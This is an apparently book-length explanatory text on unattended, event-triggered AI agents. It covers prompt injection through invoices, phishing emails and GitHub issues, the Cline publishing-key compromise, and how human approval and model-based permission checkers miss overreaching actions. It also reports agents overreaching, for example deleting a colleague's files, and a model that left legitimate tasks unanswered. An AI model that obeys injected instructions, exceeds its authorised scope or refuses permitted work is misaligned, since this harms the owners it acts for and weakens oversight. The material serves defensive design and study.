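A personal assistant often has to decide whether something has happened. Code can easily detect a new file in a folder, but a cancelled dinner may appear only as "sorry, can't make it" in a group chat. Every message is therefore an event, and the model has to read it to judge whether the condition for acting has been met.

Li, Pan and Wang (2026), in *PROEVENT*, tested how well models do this. At regular intervals, a model received the latest messages from a user's chats and had to keep the user's timetable up to date. It could insert an event, update one, delete one, or do nothing. In symbols, the model has to compute

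*S<sub>t</sub>* = *f*(*S*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *D<sub>t</sub>*)

where *S<sub>t</sub>* is the timetable at time *t* and *D<sub>t</sub>* is the set of messages since the last check. A mistake at one check carries over to the next, much as a wrong note does in an agent's memory.

The researchers first generated a sequence of changes to each planned event and then had a language model write chats to match, so they knew the right answer at every check. They made 1,249 chats and mixed in distractions, including other people's plans and plans that fell through. These are some of the results, in per cent:

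| | Changed the timetable when no change was needed | Events with every detail right | Timetables with every event right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.7 | 57.7 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.0 | 57.3 | 26.7 |
| People | 0 | 94.4 | 90.5 |

Nearly all the models acted too often. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a change at 96.5% of the checks that needed none and did nothing at 21.9% of the checks that needed one. Even GPT-5.1's much lower false-alarm rate could be a serious nuisance, because most messages don't affect anyone's timetable. If an assistant checked every half hour and only three of its 48 daily checks needed a change, a 24% false-alarm rate on the other 45 would produce about 11 unwanted changes a day.

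The prompt made a large difference. When the researchers encouraged DeepSeek-V3.2 to be more proactive, it missed only 1.4% of the needed changes but acted at 96.9% of the checks where no change was needed. When they told it to work out first whether a response was necessary, false alarms fell to 26.5% and missed changes to 8.5%. (The paper's discussion gives a smaller improvement in false alarms, from 93.4% to 40.8%.) Since both kinds of error fell, the model was judging the messages better, not just becoming more cautious.

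Some errors came from taking the wrong point of view. When a user called Jerry said he would no longer attend an activity, models often removed Jerry from the list of participants but left the activity in his own timetable. GPT-5.1 also often missed indirect requests, such as "invite the same people" as last time. On a set of such failures, it found 56% of the needed changes. Adding a prompt to update the timetable raised this to 88%, which suggests that it could work out the changes but had failed to detect that they were needed.

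GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and newer models may do considerably better. Li and colleagues admit that their chats are more repetitive than real ones, and that they kept all discussion of each event in a single chat. People often discuss real plans across several chats, which would make the task harder. Still, the results are a reason to have this kind of assistant propose changes before making them, at least until its owner has seen how often it is wrong.

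### An agent that sets its own timer

In all these examples, a person decided in advance what would start a run. Amp's *Right on Schedule* announces that agents in Amp, a coding tool, can now set their own schedules. A user can ask an agent to check on a long job every ten minutes and report when it is done. The agent sets a timer and stops. When the timer fires, the agent starts again with a saved prompt and all its earlier context.

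This still counts as an event-started run because nobody has to be there when the timer fires, but the model wrote the trigger. If the user asked for a check every ten minutes, the model only turned that request into a schedule. With a vaguer request, such as "keep an eye on this", the model also set how often to run and whether to run again.

Ordinary code can set its own timers too. Cloudflare's guide has an example that waits for a video to be ready. It first checks after 60 seconds, and after each unsuccessful check *k* it waits for

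min(60*k*, 600) seconds

The delays grow to ten minutes and then stay there. No model sets them, so the program belongs with the fixed workflows in the table above. It can still run forever, because the sample code stops only if the video service reports that the job has succeeded or failed. If the service never reports either, the program will keep checking 144 times a day.

Amp's agent starts a new run each time it wakes, because the loop stops when it goes to sleep. This is less obvious because the agent continues with the same context, which to the model would look much like one long run with pauses. If the agent had instead called a tool that waited ten minutes before returning a result, the loop would have continued and it would all have been one run.

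A step limit on each run doesn't limit the whole job. If an agent can take 30 steps per run and wakes every ten minutes, it can take 4,320 steps a day. A limit on the whole job has to be stored outside the individual runs. The harness can keep a running total of the job's steps and spending, and stop setting timers once the total reaches the limit.

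## Whose instructions an event-triggered agent follows

When a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", the same person chooses the task, writes the text that starts the run and usually controls the files that the agent will change. Asking for the work also authorises it. When an event starts the run, up to three people can share these roles:

| Role | What this person does | When an invoice arrives by email |
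|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sets up the trigger and writes the agent's instructions | The finance manager |
| Sender | Causes the event and writes the payload | The supplier, or somebody posing as the supplier |
| Account holder | Has the access that the agent uses | The clerk, whose login opens the email and accounting systems |

The finance manager has given a standing authorisation, which is permission given once, in advance, for runs whose details aren't yet known. The clerk may not know that a run is happening. The sender has no authority in the company, yet decides when the run starts and what the agent reads first. The company can set rules for its own agent but not for whoever writes to it. Reid and colleagues also stress this limit for agents that deal with other organisations' agents.

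A run that starts on a timer doesn't begin with a message from anyone. But if the agent starts at nine o'clock and reads the inbox, its context will include text from everyone who emailed overnight.

### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose the invoice for the 40 chairs arrives by email. The amount is the expected €5,040, but a line at the bottom contains a new account number and a request to update the department's records. The request may be genuine, because suppliers do change banks, or it may be fraud. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* reports a warning from Australia's cyber security agency that criminals impersonate suppliers to change banking details. Small businesses are frequent targets because they often accept such changes by email without checking them independently.

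The finance manager told the agent to compare each invoice with its order and prepare a payment request. An invoice is a request from an outsider, so the agent has to act on some of what the sender wrote, such as the amount and the due date. But the sender has no authority over the company's supplier records. The agent can therefore act on "please pay within 30 days" but not on "please use our new account," even though both are worded as requests.

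The agent could wrongly treat the line as an instruction and update the records. It could also wrongly treat the line as a fact and copy the new account number into the payment request, in which case a fraudster wouldn't need a trick aimed at AI. In early August, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails that were disguised as messages from company executives and asked accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000 for a fake software subscription. The invoices listed the fraudsters' bank accounts, and below each invoice was an invented conversation between two executives about the purchase.

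In the earlier chairs example, the agent searched the department's email and accepted a colleague's message as evidence of the higher price. A search like that could also find a conversation that the fraudster invented and included in their own email.

### Does permission given in advance cover every run?

The argument that the finance manager authorised every run has three premises: the manager foresaw that invoices would arrive and wanted the agent to process them, the text of each invoice is only data, and the agent's permissions match the job. If all three are true, every run is as well authorised as if the manager had typed the request.

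One objection to the first premise is that a trigger's condition is usually much cruder than what its owner had in mind. "A PDF has arrived in the invoices folder" is true of both genuine and fake invoices, and the manager may never have thought about invoices that change a supplier's bank account. A fair reply is that nobody who delegates work foresees every detail, and a clerk with general instructions to handle invoices still acts with the company's authority. However, a clerk who sees something odd can ask a colleague first. For an agent, the owner can limit the rule to invoices with a known supplier, an existing order and an account number already on file, and send the rest to the clerk, who will then have to check many genuine invoices too.

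The second premise holds for an ordinary program that adds up a column of figures, but not for a language model, which receives the owner's instructions and the sender's text in one sequence of tokens and has no reliable way to keep them apart. Text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction is called a prompt injection. Attackers often hide this text from people, for example by making it tiny and white or by putting it in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display.

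People often argue that good models now rarely follow injected instructions. Nakibly and Babo (2026) tested this claim in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* with 43 real attacks they had found on GitHub. They gave each attack to five models, with simulated tools that recorded requests without carrying them out. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, never carried out an injected action. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%). Its result may matter most, because small, fast models are a natural choice for agents that run on every new issue. Each model gave only one response per attack, and the prompts only approximated those of real projects.

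Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which blocked the attack but left the legitimate task undone. Even after the researchers removed the hidden text, it gave no answer in six runs.

Payloads that are meant to be instructions are a harder problem for the second premise. One of the 43 attacks targeted a small game bot whose users can request new features, which a coding agent then builds. A user requested a command that would also secretly give them a million points. The owner needed a rule about what users could ask for. Telling data from instructions would not have helped, because the agent's job was to build what users requested.

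The third premise often fails because an agent gets the access of an existing account, which covers everything a person's job might involve. The clerk's login, for instance, can change supplier records, though the invoice agent never needs to. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* cites a July 2026 news report of a flaw in Microsoft's Azure DevOps agent. An attacker could take over the agent by hiding a comment in a code review request, and the agent then acted with the reviewer's access. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate access on behalf of somebody who lacks that access.

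The owner can fix much of this by giving the agent its own account with fewer permissions. But it is still hard to know everything a run can reach, as the coding company Cline found out in February.

A standing authorisation can reasonably cover a request for payment to an account already on file, but it doesn't give the sender authority to change that account.

### When anyone can start a run

Prompt injection also happens in runs that people start, but the attacker then depends on a user to open a malicious page or ask for a summary of a malicious email. If a trigger responds to any email or public issue, the attacker's message both starts the run and gives the model the injected text. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) calls this agentic workflow injection, in which an outsider's text influences an agent "under the workflow's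 authority".

The attacker can also try again with little effort. If each email has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and a hundred strange emails might attract attention, though perhaps nobody would notice them until morning.

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments posted on GitHub between August 2025 and September 2026. They found 2,281 with hidden text addressed to AI, of which 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. These attacks were rare but well aimed:

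- 24 addressed an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorts new issues.
- 19 tried to steal passwords or access keys, 16 tried to use the agent for some side job, and 8 tried to change its verdict.
- 9 named the agent's own tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attacker must have read those first.

The true number of injection attempts is higher, because the study left out text that people can see. Some of the 43 may have been security researchers' tests. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November, 34 of the attacks were still online with the hidden text intact. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues could still read it.

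Similar text now appears in email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found messages designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that another company, Sublime Security, saw on 22 October. Financial controllers received fake invoices for around $88,000. Invisible text instructed any email agent to forward the message to an address at the controller's own company, apparently to get the invoice into the payment process. Trent doesn't report that any company paid. Sublime tested the emails on several models. Some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the attack.

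### The Cline release

Cline develops its coding agent in public on GitHub. In December 2025, the company added another company's agent to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an attacker could therefore get the agent to run the attacker's code by putting instructions in an issue's title.

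The agent had permission to read the project's code and write to issues, but not to change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with the program that built Cline's nightly releases. Somebody who controlled the agent could leave altered files there for the release program to load, and that program had access to the keys for publishing Cline's software.

A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the problem on 1 January. Cline did nothing until Khan published the details on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. Cline deleted the wrong key for npm, the service that distributes its command-line program, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that key to publish a version of the program that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers.

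The release was available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline says nobody accessed users' data, but whoever held the key could have published something much worse. The flaw and the unauthorised release are both confirmed, but Cline doesn't identify the attacker, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" got the key through prompt injection.

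Afterwards, Cline removed its issue-sorting agents and said that any future ones would be read-only and unable to run commands. It stopped using shared storage in programs that handle publishing keys, and replaced its long-lived npm key with a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run.

Cline's agent was meant to sort issues opened by strangers, but Cline had not expected that a stranger could use an issue to reach the publishing keys.

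### Limiting what a sender can do

Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* says that prompt injection has no complete technical solution, although the company sells protection against it. Designers therefore also try to limit what an injected instruction could achieve.

The simplest limit is to give the agent only the permissions it needs. Nakibly and Babo point out that an agent that labels issues has to read issues and add labels, but doesn't need a key that can change code. Fewer permissions also make an agent less useful. For example, an agent that can't run commands can't reproduce a reported bug. Cline's case shows that write access to shared storage, or to anything else a more powerful program will later read, should be counted among an agent's permissions.

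#### Keeping the sender's text apart

A harness can also record which text came from the owner and which came from outside. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes a system that decides whether to allow an agent's actions. The system treats text in user messages as the owner's wishes, but not text from web pages or tool results. If a developer's program pastes a stranger's email into a user message, the system treats the email as the owner's wishes too, and may allow an action it would otherwise block.

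A trigger's payload has to enter the context somehow, and it is easy to make the mistake of putting it in the prompt because that is the obvious place. A safer harness starts each run with a fixed message, such as "a new invoice has arrived", and has the agent open the email with a tool. The extra step adds little overhead, but the model still reads the sender's text and may follow instructions in it.

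Another design keeps that text away from the agent that can act. The accounting blog Agentic CPA recommends that a model with no tools read each email and return only the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the due date. A second agent, which has access to payments, receives those four items but not the email. An injected instruction could reach the second agent only if it passed as a plausible name, number or date. The new bank details in the chairs example wouldn't reach it either, because none of the four fields is for bank details, so the payment would go to the account on file. However, a fake invoice could still get through, because it fits the four fields as well as a real one. The second agent also wouldn't see a genuine note that the last five chairs will arrive in May.

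Filtering out hidden text takes less work. When Nakibly and Babo removed HTML comments from the 43 attacks, no model carried out any of them. But two thirds of the hidden text they found on GitHub came from projects coordinating their own agents, for instance with markers showing that an issue was taken. A blanket filter would delete those markers, so they recommend removing only hidden text written by outsiders. Agents should also check who wrote a marker before acting on it, because anyone who can comment can type the same text. In ten projects, they found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check.

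Filtering by author works fairly well on GitHub, which records the account that posted each comment. It is weaker for email. The fraudsters in Microsoft's report put the real executive's name in the sender field, so a filter that relied on the name would have let their messages through.

#### Three things not to combine

An attacker who wants to steal information through an agent needs the agent to have private data, read outside content and be able to send something out. Without any one of these, the theft fails. The invoice agent has all three, since it can search the department's email, reads invoices from strangers and can write to suppliers. Each has a different price to remove:

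| What the designer removes | What the invoice agent can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Private data | Find the email in which a colleague agreed to €126 per chair |
| Outside content | Read invoices |
| Outward communication | Ask the supplier for a corrected copy |

Removing the agent's ability to communicate externally makes the most sense here. The agent can draft its question to the supplier, and the clerk can send it in the morning.

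Outward communication can be hard to recognize. In July 2026, an attacker hid instructions in a bug report for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool, telling the project's agent to store an access key under a harmless-looking name. A later step of the workflow might then have printed the key in public, so the agent wouldn't have had to send anything itself.

The rule also protects only against leaks. A false invoice can cause a wrong payment if the agent is able to pay, even without access to private data. Attacks that change a verdict don't involve private data either. They worked best in Nakibly and Babo's test, where GPT-5.6 Luna followed four of the eight.

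#### Asking a person first

The harness can wait for a person's approval before taking an action that nobody can undo, such as a bank transfer. Nobody may be there to answer, so Agenta, which makes software for building agents, advises owners to decide beforehand what an unattended agent may do without asking and what it must never do. The invoice agent works this way, leaving only the payment for the clerk to approve.

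Approval helps only if the clerk can see what is unusual. A request for €5,040 to a familiar supplier looks correct, and the clerk may miss the new account number among the other details. Code can compare that number with the one on file and flag the difference. Trent recommends confirming any change of bank details by phone. The clerk should use a number from the company's own records, since the fraudster may have put a false one on the invoice. If two of the department's 200 invoices a month contain new bank details and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take 20 minutes a month. A genuine supplier who is hard to reach may be paid a few days late.

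## Supervising an agent while it works

A clerk who approves payments is supervising an agent, and so is a developer who watches a test repair and stops it when it edits the wrong file. An agent can also stop to ask a question, and a person can leave approvals to a second model. Claude Code offers all four, and each requires something different from the supervisor:

| Form of supervision | What the supervisor must know | How quickly they must act |
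|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What the action will do, and whether it fits what they asked for | At any time, because the run waits, though a slow answer holds up the work |
| Watching, with the power to interrupt | What the agent is doing now and is about to do | Before the next action that can't be undone, perhaps within seconds |
| Answering the agent's questions | The fact or preference that the agent lacks | At any time if the run waits, though the answer may be useless if the agent asked too late |
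| Delegating approval to another model | Which actions to allow, well enough to write it down | Before the run starts, and again if the model keeps blocking the agent |

Watching an agent helps only if the person can stop it from wherever they are, which Summer Yue couldn't do when her agent was deleting her email.

### Does approving every action keep a person in control?

When a person must approve every action, the agent does nothing without their consent. But they stay in control only if they are available to answer, read each request, and understand both its effect and how it combines with earlier actions.

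#### Reading the request

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This doesn't show that people have stopped reading the prompts. If one request in 100 were harmful, somebody who read everything and never made a mistake would accept 99% of requests, only slightly fewer than somebody who accepted them all without looking. Both rates are above 93%, so the figure isn't enough to tell whether users are careful. It also doesn't show which requests people refused. They may have turned down harmless ones because they preferred another approach, and accepted harmful ones.

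Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%, and adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This is some evidence that people review plans more carefully, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

A better measure is the share of harmful requests that people catch. Anthropic had a research vendor test this with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. People at work may do better, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. But the low stakes don't explain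 the decline, because they were equally low throughout each session.

Developers call this loss of attention approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified it as a core weakness of human approval.

People describe themselves as more careful than the experiment suggests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% reported reading requests carefully, 34% skimming them and 21% approving by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated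 approvals as a stable preference. A system that learned from such approvals could start approving the kinds of requests its user had been too tired to read.

#### Understanding the effect

A user can read an agent's entire permission request and still not know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that permission prompts usually show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

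Describing actions in plain language only partly helps users catch an agent's overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or refused 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Each prompt explained the action in ordinary words, including any amount, recipient or data involved. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved these 40% of the time. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, permanently deleting an old timesheet 35%, and posting publicly that the user was travelling 21%.

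Some of these approvals are reasonable, since a traveller may be glad the assistant confirmed the flight. But the deletion shows that the person has to both understand an action and compare it with the original request, which the prompt may not repeat.

#### Seeing how actions combine

An action can be harmless by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. Several steps later, the agent requests permission to send a file called report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and tool are allowed, and the file name is unremarkable, but an earlier step filled the file with the complete invoice data.

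They tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six legitimate and six forbidden requests:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits, and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
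| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests, although half the requests they saw were forbidden. Someone who sees one forbidden request in a thousand has much less reason to be suspicious.

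Some products reduce this problem by asking for approval of larger units of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin requests approval for its plan and later for the finished code change. A person who reads a whole plan can see how its steps fit together. But a plan can't include what the agent will find while it works, so reviewing the finished change is still necessary.

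#### Being there to answer

Approval also requires somebody who is both available and skilled enough to catch mistakes. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on earlier research to argue that long use of automation wears down the skills that supervision depends on. If they are right, a clerk who has approved an agent's work for two years may be worse at spotting a wrong invoice than at the start.

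Approval is still useful, but it works better for a few important actions than for all of them. The accounts department handles about 200 invoices a month, or ten each working day. If each payment takes 39 seconds to approve, the clerk needs under seven minutes a day. A developer who spent 39 seconds on each of 200 approval prompts in a coding session would need more than two hours.

### How people supervise Claude Code

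Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how closely people supervise agents in real work. Claude Code's records let the researchers follow whole sessions, but only in one product that people use mostly for programming. They also sampled 998,481 tool requests from other companies' software, which covered many more uses but couldn't be linked into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so a Claude model classified them.

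Researchers measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. These are elapsed times, so they can't be compared directly with METR's time horizons.

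Later data from outside Anthropic look similar. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses records from the company's customers, found that the median Claude Code session lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Some of the longest runs were mostly waiting, including one that spent over three hours on an automated build. Jellyfish Research also found little human involvement in 83% of the longest stretches, compared with 9% of ordinary ones, but it defines a stretch as ending when the user types something, so long stretches will almost always contain little human activity.

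#### From approving to interrupting

In Anthropic's study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. Beginners approve each action, so they can reject one before it runs and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of practitioners reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents, but 40% also reported letting an agent run with little monitoring.

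Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures on automatic approval cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from others from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people discovering the setting that turns it off.

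Not every interruption catches a mistake, either. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The study doesn't measure how many stretches went wrong without an interruption, so the 9% figure can't show whether watching the agent is effective.

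In the wider sample, people seemed to supervise agents less on more complex tasks. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool requests on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. About 8,000 actions in the sample (0.8%) appeared irreversible, few enough that asking a person about each one might be practical.

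The study covers one company's models over a few months, and nearly half of the tool requests came from software engineering. Code is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and undo changes. In work such as law or accounting, checking the result may take as much skill as producing it.

### When the agent asks

In Anthropic's study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to request a password or other access, and 11% to get approval. This suggests that the model can partly detect its own uncertainty, but the data don't show that its questions were necessary or came at the right time.

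When an agent's goal is unclear, clarifying it early helps much more than clarifying it late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at set points in the run. On one benchmark, agents with complete instructions succeeded at least once in three attempts 80% of the time, compared with 40% when the goal was unclear and never clarified. Clarifying the goal 10% of the way through the run raised the rate to 78%. Clarifying it 30% of the way through raised the rate to only 50%, and by 70% clarification no longer helped.

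The paper also concludes that information about which data to use stays valuable until about halfway through a run. But on the same benchmark, the gain had already fallen to three percentage points 30% of the way through, so it seems safer to supply this information early too.

When free to choose, the models asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

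An agent also has to notice when it lacks information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hid three to five essential details in each task, so that the agent would usually discover the gaps only while working. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in up to three attempts. When it had to decide when to ask, it solved 39%, the best result of the four models tested. On software repairs, no model solved more than 10%. The test is strict because an agent must resolve every gap to succeed. Opus asked for 61% of the missing details in the database tasks, and at that rate an agent would cover all the gaps in a task with four in 14% of attempts.

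These models date from early 2026 or before, but newer ones still seem to ask too few clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026), users often left out requirements in information tasks, but GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of these tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. A supervisor therefore can't assume that an agent that asks no questions has understood the task.

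### Leaving approval to another model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether risky actions can go ahead. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic, reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For most other actions, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to allow something it shouldn't.

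The checker has to judge what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. For example, a user who says "Clean up my branches" hasn't authorised the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server. A blocked agent can try another approach, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

#### How often the checker is wrong

Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also collected 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and the checker missed 17% of them. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 harmless actions is

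1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.55

or 55%. In practice, errors probably cluster, because an agent that needs the same unusual command ten times may get the same wrong answer each time. More runs would then have no wrong blocks at all, and a few would have many. A single wrong block usually costs only another attempt.

The 17% figure is much less certain because it comes from only 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, by a standard calculation. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

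The company could have used the fast first stage alone as a stricter checker. It missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reviews the flagged actions and reverses most of the wrong blocks, but it also lets more overreaching actions through.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what it replaces. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Only six testers refused a command that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their approval would have raised the share blocked by only 0.6 percentage points. This is strong evidence against relying on tired people to catch obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

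#### Limits that nobody wrote down

A checker does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three products on deliberately incomplete requests in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one request, the user asked an agent to delete old files from a set of experiments without mentioning that some belonged to a colleague. The agent tried to delete the colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

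In the first runs, the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of such actions. The researchers then submitted the same actions again, with and without a sentence in the request that specified what the agent could change:

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits written down | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% and 2% |
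| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% and 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% and 2% |

The samples are small, with only 24 forbidden actions for Claude Code, and they measure something different from Anthropic's 17%. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checker had little chance of applying it. The person who made the request might have caught these actions easily, because that person knew whose files the request meant.

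Writing the limits down also improved the agents' own choices. When the researchers reran the full tasks with the limits included, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help.

But people may not want to commit themselves in advance. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 participants set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They later approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve each action from the start. An "ask" rule postpones the decision, and people may be less careful when they make it later.

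### A run that starts at 3 a.m.

If an invoice arrives at three in the morning and the agent needs approval, the request waits in a queue until the clerk starts work at nine. The Singapore document describes a suitable design in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents the relevant information, and resumes only after a person has made an explicit, recorded decision. A six-hour wait hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days, but it matters a lot if the agent needs to restart a failed website. Requests also pile up overnight, and a clerk who arrives to find 60 of them may give the last ones very little attention.

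Nobody watches an agent run overnight unless someone is on a night shift. An automatic alarm can wake a person, but they need time to understand a run they haven't been following, and the agent may still be working in the meantime. Overnight supervision must therefore rely on limits in code on steps, spending and permitted tools, with a review after the run.

A question from the agent also goes unanswered until morning. The agent can wait, guess, or finish whatever doesn't depend on the answer. In the chairs example, it left the clerk a note about the unexplained €90. The finance manager could also answer some questions in advance, such as what to do about a delivery charge that isn't in the order. This is most useful for questions about the goal, because those answers help little once the run is well under way.

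Automatic approval changes least at night, because the checker works the same way at any hour. The robotics company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and return finished code changes by morning. But nobody is there overnight to take over after repeated blocks, and Claude Code ends the run after them when it has no user interface. Unconnected errors by the checker are unlikely to cause this. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, 20 wrong blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average, and the chance that any three particular harmless actions would all be blocked is about one in 16 million. More likely, the agent has reached a real limit or kept retrying a harmless action that the checker misjudges every time. In either case the work stays unfinished until morning, and the owner's standing authorisation has to specify whether that is acceptable.

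## Finding out what an unattended run did, and who answers for it

When the clerk arrives at nine, the invoice agent has been idle for hours. Nobody watched it work, so the clerk can find out what it did only from what the system saved overnight.

### What a record needs to contain

Suppose an auditor asks in the spring why the company paid €126 per chair when the order says €120. To answer, somebody has to reconstruct the run:

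| Item | For the chairs invoice | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new PDF at 2:10 am, with its event number | Whether the run should have started, and whether it started twice |
| Payload | An exact copy of the invoice | What the agent read, if the supplier has since replaced the file |
| Instructions in force | The finance manager's instructions as they stood that night, and the model's version | Whether the agent broke a rule or the rule came later |
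| Actions | Each tool request, with its details and time | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Results | The colleague's email, the delivery note, any errors or refusals | Whether €126 came from evidence or from a misreading |
| Permissions | What the agent's account could reach, and who approved the payment | Whether a limit failed or never existed |
| Cost | Steps, tokens and elapsed time | Whether the agent got stuck and repeated itself |

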